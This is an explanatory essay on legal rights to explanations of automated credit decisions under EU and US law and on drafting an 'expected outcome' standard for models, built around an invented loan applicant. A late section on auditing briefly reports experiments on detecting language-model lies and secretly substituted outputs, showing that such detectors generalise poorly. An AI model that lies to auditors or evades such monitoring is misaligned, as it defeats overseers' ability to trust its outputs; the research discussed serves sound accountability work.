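The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company may meet it by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The Court reasoned that people can't contest a decision effectively if they don't understand how a company reached it. The ruling largely settled an academic dispute over whether the GDPR contains a binding right to have individual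 decisions explained, which some scholars had denied in 2017.

The lender therefore can't satisfy the nurse by sending her 800 decision trees or a sentence about "advanced analytics". It could rerun its model on changed versions of her application, as its developer does in testing, and tell her the results. Without the effect of the hour, her predicted chance of default would have been 9%, and the lender would have accepted her. With a ten-year credit file, her predicted chance of default would have been 4%.

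She would then know that she lost the loan because she applied at three in the morning. But both statements describe the model, and neither shows that people who apply at night default more often. The lender also chooses which changes to report. If it mentioned only her short file, it would omit something it "actually applied", but the Court did not specify how many factors an explanation must include.

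Austrian law had generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected any such blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The nurse might never learn the model's exact weights, but someone independent could check whether the lender's explanation matches them.

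### Newer European rules, and the ones that changed

EU countries had to apply a revised Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and suits the nurse's case better than the GDPR does. When a lender's assessment of her ability to repay involves automated processing, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The decision need not be "based solely on" automated processing, as the GDPR requires, so she has these rights even if an officer made the final decision. The directive also bars lenders from using social network data in the assessment. She relies on her country's law implementing the directive.

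Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The nurse could ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the credit directive, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for borrowers and more for job applicants whom an employer rejects using a model.

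The Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, has made it unclear when the nurse can use Article 86. Lawmakers separated the part about AI because they had to act before deadlines in August 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), and its final adoption came on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). That part postpones the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it arguably already applies. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk appear to be among those postponed, so the nurse may have to wait.

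The part of the Omnibus that amends the GDPR is not yet law. The Commission wanted to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments also resisted the change in the Council, whose explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition.

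The note does accept another of the Commission's changes, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change would defeat the nurse's best argument that the lender should not have automated her refusal, but she could still demand human review and contest the result.

The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might accuse an applicant of this for seeking evidence for a dispute about a loan. At present, people need not give a reason. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records even to prepare a claim against the dentist. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would require the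 company to show that the person intended to abuse the right. Its examples of abuse include provoking a refusal to claim compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. That wording would better protect an honest request from the nurse.

The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Pliauškaitė reported in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the proposal was still going through the legislative process on 3 December. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply in their original form.

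### Why wrong conclusions are harder to challenge than wrong data

If the lender has recorded the nurse's salary incorrectly, Article 16 of the GDPR lets her have it corrected. She can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement about her years abroad. But the model has no column for such a statement, so her score might not change. She also can't prove the 12% wrong, because it is an inference that can't be verified.

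Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct, delete or object to them are much weaker than the rights over data that people supply. They attribute this to the Court of Justice, which in their reading has consistently treated data protection law as a way to control what goes into a decision, and has left challenges to an evaluation to the laws for the field concerned, such as employment or credit.

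In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal document about their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the legal analysis of those facts was not. It reasoned that access to the analysis would not have helped the applicants check their data, and that data protection law was not meant to give them access to administrative documents.

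In 2017 the Court took a broader view in *Nowak*, about a candidate who had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland. It held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The right to correction did not let him improve his answers afterwards, but it would apply if somebody had mixed up two scripts or if the comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought.

On that reasoning, if the model gave the nurse 12% and the lender's file shows 21%, the lender has to correct the file. If the file shows 12%, it is accurate even if 4% would have been a better estimate, because it correctly records what the model predicted.

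### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that an explanation comes only after a decision, and that it can identify the assumption that led to the decision without showing that the assumption was justified. They therefore propose a new right that would require companies to justify certain inferences in advance and let people challenge them afterwards.

It would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and is used in an important decision, which means one with legal or similarly significant effects, as in Article 22. The nurse's 12% meets the second test. A shop's guess that a customer is pregnant could meet the first, even if the shop uses it only to choose advertisements.

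Before drawing such inferences, the company would have to justify three things:

1. The data: why it is acceptable to draw inferences from them at all.
2. The inference: why it is relevant and acceptable for this purpose or this type of decision.
3. The method: whether the data and the technique are accurate and statistically reliable.

The lender could easily justify using missed payments. The hour of application would be harder to defend, even if it improves accuracy, because the first requirement concerns whether the data are acceptable to use as well as whether they are predictive. Legislatures can also decide which data are unacceptable, as the credit directive does by banning the use of social networks to assess borrowers.

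To meet the second requirement, the lender would have to show why recorded default within 24 months is a fair basis for refusing a loan. That would expose a badly chosen target, such as one that counts as defaulters people who pay late but repay in full.

The third requirement calls for test results. For example, the developer's search for slices suggested that the model overestimates risk for borrowers over 30 with short credit files. If the nurse is over 30, she could use this result to contest her score without proving what she would have done.

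The other half of the proposal would let the applicant challenge an unreasonable inference after the lender has drawn it. She could dispute the lender's use of the hour at which she applied, or supply the foreign credit history missing from her file. The right wouldn't guarantee her a loan or require every inference to be true. Its main weakness is the word "acceptable", because people can agree on how to measure a model's accuracy and still disagree about whether a lender may penalise someone for applying at night.

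### Objections to the proposal

The right applies only if an inference about a person counts as that person's data, which the Court seemed to deny in *YS*. Its later judgments have weakened that position. In *Nowak*, it treated an examiner's opinion as personal data. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. It then applied Article 22 to the calculation of a score in the SCHUFA judgment.

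Wachter and Mittelstadt consider the definition less important than whether people have any recourse over how others see them, and the Court's position has changed less on recourse. In the SCHUFA case, the Court cited a passage in the GDPR's preamble that requires companies to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and to minimise errors, which resembles the third justification. But the preamble does not require a company to show its evidence to the people it scores before using the model, and neither judgment requires a company to defend its choice of data as acceptable.

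Companies may also object that a justification would reveal trade secrets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in 2014, before the GDPR, when it allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula and weights secret, although people could find out which of their data it had used. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addresses this objection by letting a regulator see the secret without making it public. Much of the justification would not be secret. For example, the lender can publish how often its predictions were right for people with short files without publishing the model's weights.

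The cost per application depends on how many applications the lender receives. Suppose the justification costs 150,000 euros and the lender uses the model for three years. A lender with 50,000 applications a year would pay one euro per application, which is hard to call excessive. A small lender with 500 applications a year would pay 100 euros per application and might have to stop using its own model. It could buy a scoring service that already has a justification, but if that justification is based on another lender's customers, it might not hold for the small lender's customers.

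The last objection is that a prediction about someone's finances is an opinion, which people are free to hold. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a credit rating as an opinion protected by freedom of expression. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. The objection is weak when a lender acts on the opinion, because the law already restricts the grounds on which lenders may refuse people. It is stronger against the part of the proposal that covers inferences that only damage a reputation, because that part could apply to people who express a view but make no decision.

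### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less justification from lenders, but applicants receive reasons more routinely. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Stating only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

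Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose the true reason for a refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. But the lender doesn't have to explain why that factor counted against them. The nurse could therefore receive a letter that lists the hour of her application as a reason but gives no evidence that the hour matters.

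The commentary also describes ways to choose the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified:

$$d_j = c_j(x) - \bar{c}_j$$

Here $c_j(x)$ is the number of percentage points that factor $j$ adds to applicant $x$'s predicted risk, and $\bar{c}_j$ is the average for applicants just inside the cut-off. The factors with the largest positive differences are the main reasons. The table gives invented figures for the nurse.

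| Factor | Effect on the nurse's risk | Average just inside the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit file | +6.0 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Hour of application | +3.0 | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| Existing debts | −1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Income | −2.0 | +1.1 | −3.1 |

Her letter should name the short file and the hour. Calculating each factor's effect is straightforward for a logistic regression. In a model made of 800 trees, the effect of one factor depends on the others, and different ways of dividing the total among them may put the reasons in a different order. The reasons must still describe factors that the lender used. If the language model drafts a letter that cites "too many recent credit applications" and the credit model did not use them, the lender has broken the rule.

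The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds rights when a lender relies on a report from a credit agency. The nurse would learn which agency supplied the report, could get a free copy, and could dispute errors in it. The lender may also have to tell her the score it used. As in Europe, the right to correction protects mainly against wrong data, so this right would do little for her, because her file is short but contains no errors.

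The federal government has become less active in this area. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these laws, warned lenders that the complexity of an algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents and cut back its enforcement. In November 2025 it proposed ending lenders' liability under Regulation B for practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it, and an applicant can sue a lender that does not.

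### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator has written rules that resemble the European ones more closely. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those tools. The requirements cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

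A business covered by the rules must tell people about the tool before using it on them. It must usually let them opt out, though in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. If a person asks, the business must also explain the tool's logic, how the tool produced an output about them, and how the business used that output. It does not have to disclose trade secrets, and unlike the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the rules do not require it to submit them to a regulator for a decision on each request.

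If the lender were Californian, the nurse would probably still have to rely on the federal letter, with its short list of reasons and no right to a human review. California's rules name lending as a significant decision, so from January she could apparently demand much the same explanation as from a European lender, were it not for two exemptions in the state's privacy law. The law exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, and that covers most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a loan. It also largely exempts the use of credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

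## Drafting an expected-outcome standard for affected people

"Expected outcome" has no settled legal meaning, so anyone who uses the phrase in a law, contract or company policy has to define it. Drafters have little to copy, because even the general rules on AI and injury are unsettled. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to guide US courts, was still a draft when the institute scheduled a project meeting for June 2026.

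A drafter has to choose whose expectation counts, what it covers, at what date a court judges the model, and who has to prove the case.

### Whose expectation counts

To expect something can mean to predict it or to be entitled to it. A teacher may expect half the class to hand in homework late and still expect everyone to hand it in on time. A legal standard needs the second sense. Under a standard based on prediction, a model that everybody knows to be bad would pass, because everybody would predict its bad results.

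Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that ordinary people are also poor at predicting how models will behave. Humans who speak fluently usually have good sense, so people assume that a fluent model understands things as a human would. Few would have guessed that Claude would stock an office vending machine with tungsten cubes when put in charge of it. The companies that build models can investigate such behaviour, but they have little incentive to do so or to publish their findings. Rane's argument is a good reason not to ask what a borrower would have predicted, though she can still have a view on what a lender should be allowed to hold against her.

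Developers can state expectations precisely enough to test, but they can also choose ones that are easy to meet. *Operational Agency* (2026) would hold developers to the care of a prudent expert, who would know what is achievable. How strict that standard is depends on who decides what prudence requires. According to a review of the legal scholar Choi's work on Jotwell, an online law journal, a jury sets the ordinary standard of care, while the profession sets the standard for doctors and lawyers. If few lenders test their models on people with short credit files, a lender that skips this test could still meet a standard based on professional custom.

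Affected people know things that developers miss, for example that a nurse may apply for a loan at three in the morning because she has just finished work. But they can disagree, and people who have returned from abroad may have no organisation to speak for them. It seems best for affected people to help write the expectations, for experts to say which ones a model can meet, and for a regulator or a court to settle disputes.

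### What the expectation covers

A standard can cover a single output, a rate of failure, or how an organisation builds and tests its model. A standard for single outputs is closest to what the affected person wants, and it works when somebody can check the output, as with a false statement in a letter. It works badly for the nurse's 12% figure, because nobody will learn whether she would have repaid.

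A rate can be measurable even when single outputs are not. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an AI system negligent if it injures people more often than the average for everyone doing the same task, human or AI. If AI systems do a share $w$ of the work, a system with injury rate $r$ is negligent when

$$r > (1-w)\,r_{\text{human}} + w\,r_{\text{AI}}$$

Suppose human drivers injure four people per ten million miles and AI drivers injure two. If a system is negligent when it does worse than the average across all drivers, one that injures three is acceptable while AI does 10% of the driving, because the average is 3.8. Once AI does 80%, the average falls to 2.4 and the same system is negligent. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) instead compares AI's behavior with a reasonable person's, but Diamantis thinks a purely human comparison sets too low a bar for tasks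 that AI should do better. Neither comparison is easy to apply to the lender, which never observes its wrongful refusals, though it can count how often its model breaks a stated rule.

A process standard avoids the need for outcomes. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that a coin toss will give the right answer for some people and is still an unacceptable way to sentence them. They propose that nobody should use a data-driven rule to harm a person without first taking enough care to exclude the possibility that the rule does not fit that person. The care required depends on three things:

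- Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. More detail can backfire. If the lender added a column for years abroad, its model would have only about 40 past borrowers to compare with the nurse.
- Uncertainty comes partly from missing information, which the lender could collect, and partly from events that nobody can know yet, such as whether she will lose her job next year.
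- Harm determines how much uncertainty is tolerable. An organisation needs more certainty to refuse someone a mortgage than to choose which advertisement to show them.

A person can claim this right without proving that the rule was wrong about them, and a wrong prediction does not by itself violate the right. That suits credit decisions well. The proposal's weakness is that it does not specify how certain a decision-maker must be before imposing a given harm, so a court would have to decide this or a legislature set thresholds.

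A notice could tell people that they may be unlike the cases a model was trained on. Yousefzadeh and Cao suggested a clause for Article 13 of the EU's AI Act under which every decision by an AI system would come with information on whether the model had extrapolated, and in what respects. They give the example of a loan applicant who is a young, very well educated immigrant, a combination absent from the training data, and would have a loan officer review the model's decision. They don't want to ban extrapolation, which can be harmless. They answer critics who first want evidence of harm by comparing the disclosure to that of government spending, which is published so that people can find any that is improper, without assuming that all of it is.

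The comparison is persuasive, but if notices were based on the convex hull, the nurse might not get one, or nearly everyone might if the data had many yes-or-no columns. A duty based on the number of similar past cases would serve her better.

### When to judge the model

Judging a developer's choices as of the design stage is fair to the developer, and some faults, such as a badly chosen target, already exist then. Judging the model as of its release helps because test results should exist by that date. But suppose the lender's model was accurate at release and everyone's odds of default have since fallen by a third, so that the nurse's 12% should now be about 8.3%. A court that considered only the release would miss this error.

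Using the date of the decision therefore protects affected people best, provided the court ignores what nobody could have known that day. The lender might still have a defence, because the final outcomes of its loans take up to 24 months to appear and the change may have been too recent to detect. A model that is fit for one use can also be unfit for another, so Rane would require a new review whenever a company puts a tested model to a different use.

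The three dates matter only after someone complains. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the most advanced systems also urgently need government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks beforehand.

### Who has to prove it

Rane would place much of the burden on the companies that create and use AI, through two presumptions for regulators and two for courts. Regulators would presume that people will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI, and that companies need incentives to test for safety and share the results. Courts would presume that AI behaves differently from people and less predictably, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant possibility of harm. The presumption about incentives is a reason for legislation, since it could not determine the outcome of any single case.

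Companies could rebut the presumptions with several kinds of evidence:

- published analyses of the model's behaviour, including the ways it is likely to fail with ordinary users
- tests by independent outsiders on a representative sample of actual uses, with no bad results left out
- data and code that let others verify the tests, if necessary shared only with trusted outsiders to protect trade secrets
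- a review of any new use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released audits, which Rane overlooks in saying that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no behavioural testing. But companies choose what to release, so the demand for independent tests is still reasonable.

It is harder to decide what a successful rebuttal should achieve. Rane expects companies to share bad results because disclosure makes the harm more foreseeable to others and the company less responsible. That could suit a city deciding where to allow self-driving cars. But a published warning that the model is unreliable for people with short files doesn't help the nurse, who can't change her file or the lender's model. A drafter should therefore make clear that publishing a fault does not excuse a company for leaving it in place.

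The presumptions are most useful where current law requires no test. Rane imagines a hiring model that never selects student athletes, people with red hair or applicants from one postcode. US discrimination law protects none of these groups, so the company has no duty to look for the pattern and the applicants have no claim. People who apply for loans at night are in much the same position.

Courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that under *res ipsa loquitur*, a court presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, and the defendant has to show otherwise. Access to evidence is one reason to go further. Rane recounts that in a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the defence long maintained that it did not have the data showing the cause, until the plaintiffs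 hired a forensic expert to recover it. The jury's verdict was $329 million.

Cen and Raghavan suggest sharing the burden of proof in three stages, modelled on US employment discrimination law. The nurse would first show that the lender had not properly considered harm, individualisation or uncertainty, perhaps because it had lent to so few people like her. The lender could answer that reviewing every application by hand would cost too much. She could then propose a cheaper alternative, such as reviewing only applicants with fewer than 100 similar past borrowers.

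If several companies contributed to the decision, the standard also has to assign each a duty. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that AI failures are foreseeable as a class but points out that this does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. An applicant deals only with the lender, so it makes sense for her to claim against the lender, which can then pursue its suppliers.

### What evidence auditors can get

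Whoever bears the burden needs access to the model. An auditor cannot determine how a finished model behaves from its training data, training procedure or untrained structure, because models that share all three can still differ. Cen and Alur (2024) therefore conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, which means sending the model inputs of their choice and seeing the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the same minimum for audits of leading AI companies, and adds that auditors should see records such as incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs.

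More access helps auditors answer some questions much more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the model, the number of queries they could make and their size. More queries and larger auditors helped most in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, while access to activations added little. Auditors given only the predictions did no better than guessing at detecting a developer who secretly substituted the model's answer to a different input, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUC for this task by 0.08 on average, and activations added about 0.11 more.

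These two experiments used small artificial models, so the figures won't carry over directly to a lender, but the reason for the difference probably will. An auditor can calculate a group average from outputs alone, but can't tell from a plausible false output where it came from. In a third experiment, on lies by language models, auditors with full access had an AUC of 0.99 for the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 for new kinds. A court should therefore be wary of a lie detector that nobody has tested on the kind of statement in dispute.

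In practice, auditors often get less than they need. Goyal and colleagues report that when outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Records can also be weak evidence. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the Act does not require a way to detect later changes to them.

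### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration. No legislature has adopted it.

Under the draft standard, an organisation that uses a model to make or support decisions with significant effects on people must first publish what it expects of the model, including how outputs should respond to changes in a person's data and the highest failure rate it will accept. It must consult the people whom the decisions affect, and may not loosen an expectation merely because other models fail as often. An independent tester must check these expectations on cases that represent the model's actual use, every year and after any major change, and the organisation must publish the results. The organisation must tell a person if the training data contain few similar cases. If the person asks, it must also run the model on up to ten changed versions of their data and disclose the results.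 If there are few similar cases, or if the results break a published expectation, the organisation may not rely on the output against the person, and a qualified reviewer who has not seen the output must decide instead. In a dispute, the organisation must prove that it complied, judged by what it knew or could reasonably have discovered on the day of the decision. If it cannot, the person may claim a new decision and compensation for resulting losses.

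The limit of ten versions gives people a little black-box access without letting a competitor copy the model one query at a time.

Suppose the lender has published two expectations, that a higher income never raises the predicted risk and that the model breaks this rule for at most 2% of applicants. The nurse asks the lender to score her file again with 10% more income, and her predicted risk rises from 12% to 13%. Neither of the explanations that excused some of the lender's earlier violations applies to her, because she has no debts, so her ratio of debt to income stays at zero, and she has proved her salary.

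Under an output standard, this proves that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, assuming that more income doesn't make her riskier. But 12% isn't necessarily too high, because if 13% is right for the higher income, her actual risk is at least 13% and the lender has underestimated it. Both predictions are above the 10% cut-off, so the inconsistency did not cause the refusal.

Under a rate standard, one case proves almost nothing. The developer's earlier test is more informative. After the false alarms, it left 31 faults in 2,000 pairs, or 1.55%. Whether that meets the 2% limit depends on what Cen and Alur call the presumption. If $p$ is the true rate, the auditor can start from either of two assumptions and abandon it only on strong evidence:

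$$\text{compliance: } p \le 2\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{non-compliance: } p > 2\%$$

If the auditor presumes compliance, the lender passes, because 31 faults are fewer than the 40 that a rate of 2% would produce on average. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender has to show that a rate of 2% would rarely produce so few faults. It would produce 31 or fewer about 8% of the time, so the lender fails at the usual 5% threshold. A larger test might let it pass, so presuming non-compliance gives the lender a reason to supply more data, while presuming compliance gives it a reason to supply less. Cen and Alur criticize a New York City law on hiring software for requiring "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying the presumption.

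The nurse's result shows that a test requiring few resources can expose the fault, so under a process standard her case depends on whether the lender ran that test and how it responded. She has a strong case if the lender released the model knowing about the 31 faults. If it repaired the model, retested it on new applications and found no faults, her result alone would not prove carelessness.

The clause sets a different consequence for each kind of evidence. The broken expectation entitles the nurse to a reviewer who has not seen the 12%. A loan officer would probably have guessed 3% or 4%. She would have had this right even without the income test, because the lender has so few similar borrowers. If the lender also can't prove that it did the required testing, she can claim the extra interest she paid on a loan from another lender.

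### Objections

A rate standard alone does not help the people who are wronged. With 50,000 applicants a year, a 2% limit lets the lender break its own rule for up to 1,000 people a year. The clause's individual review helps some of them, but only if the error shows up as a broken expectation or a lack of similar cases. Someone with a common history will probably never find out about an error if the model's answers are consistent.

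A lender could satisfy a process standard on paper by publishing easy expectations, paying a friendly tester and filing the results. Consultation and independent testing make this harder, though a tester who depends on the lender for work has a reason to be lenient. Records can also help claimants. *Operational Agency* recalls a case in which tugboat operators were at fault for not having radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried radios. It argues that a developer who ignores warnings already in its own safety records is in a weaker position than those operators. However, a rule that punished companies only for ignoring recorded warnings would encourage them not to look for faults. This is the best argument for making the organisation prove that it tested, so that a missing test counts against it at least as much as a bad result.

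Expectations may also fall as people get used to errors. If everyone knows that language models invent facts, a company could argue that nobody is entitled to expect better. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which examines invented citations in legal work, supports the opposite conclusion. It treats fabrication as a foreseeable engineering risk, and a lawyer who could foresee it has less excuse for not checking. Diamantis's standard becomes stricter as systems improve, but it would loosen if many companies adopted the same poor model. The clause therefore forbids an organisation from lowering an expectation because others fail as often, although it can't stop an organisation from setting a low expectation at the start.

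Finally, strict rules may keep out models that make fewer mistakes than people. In the invented hospital, where doctors injure 50 of 1,000 patients alone and 30 with a model's help, 20 more patients are injured for every 1,000 treated while the model awaits approval. This objection applies most strongly to Rane's presumption against using AI for potentially harmful decisions, even though a company can rebut that presumption. Diamantis argues that strict regulation and strict liability both go too far, and that comparing injury rates would lead companies to release every system that makes people safer and no others. The driving example casts some doubt on this, because once the average is 2.4, a system with a rate of 3 counts as negligent even if it would replace human drivers with a rate of 4. It would be more accurate to compare a new model with whatever it would replace, which for the lender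 might be a loan officer or last year's model.
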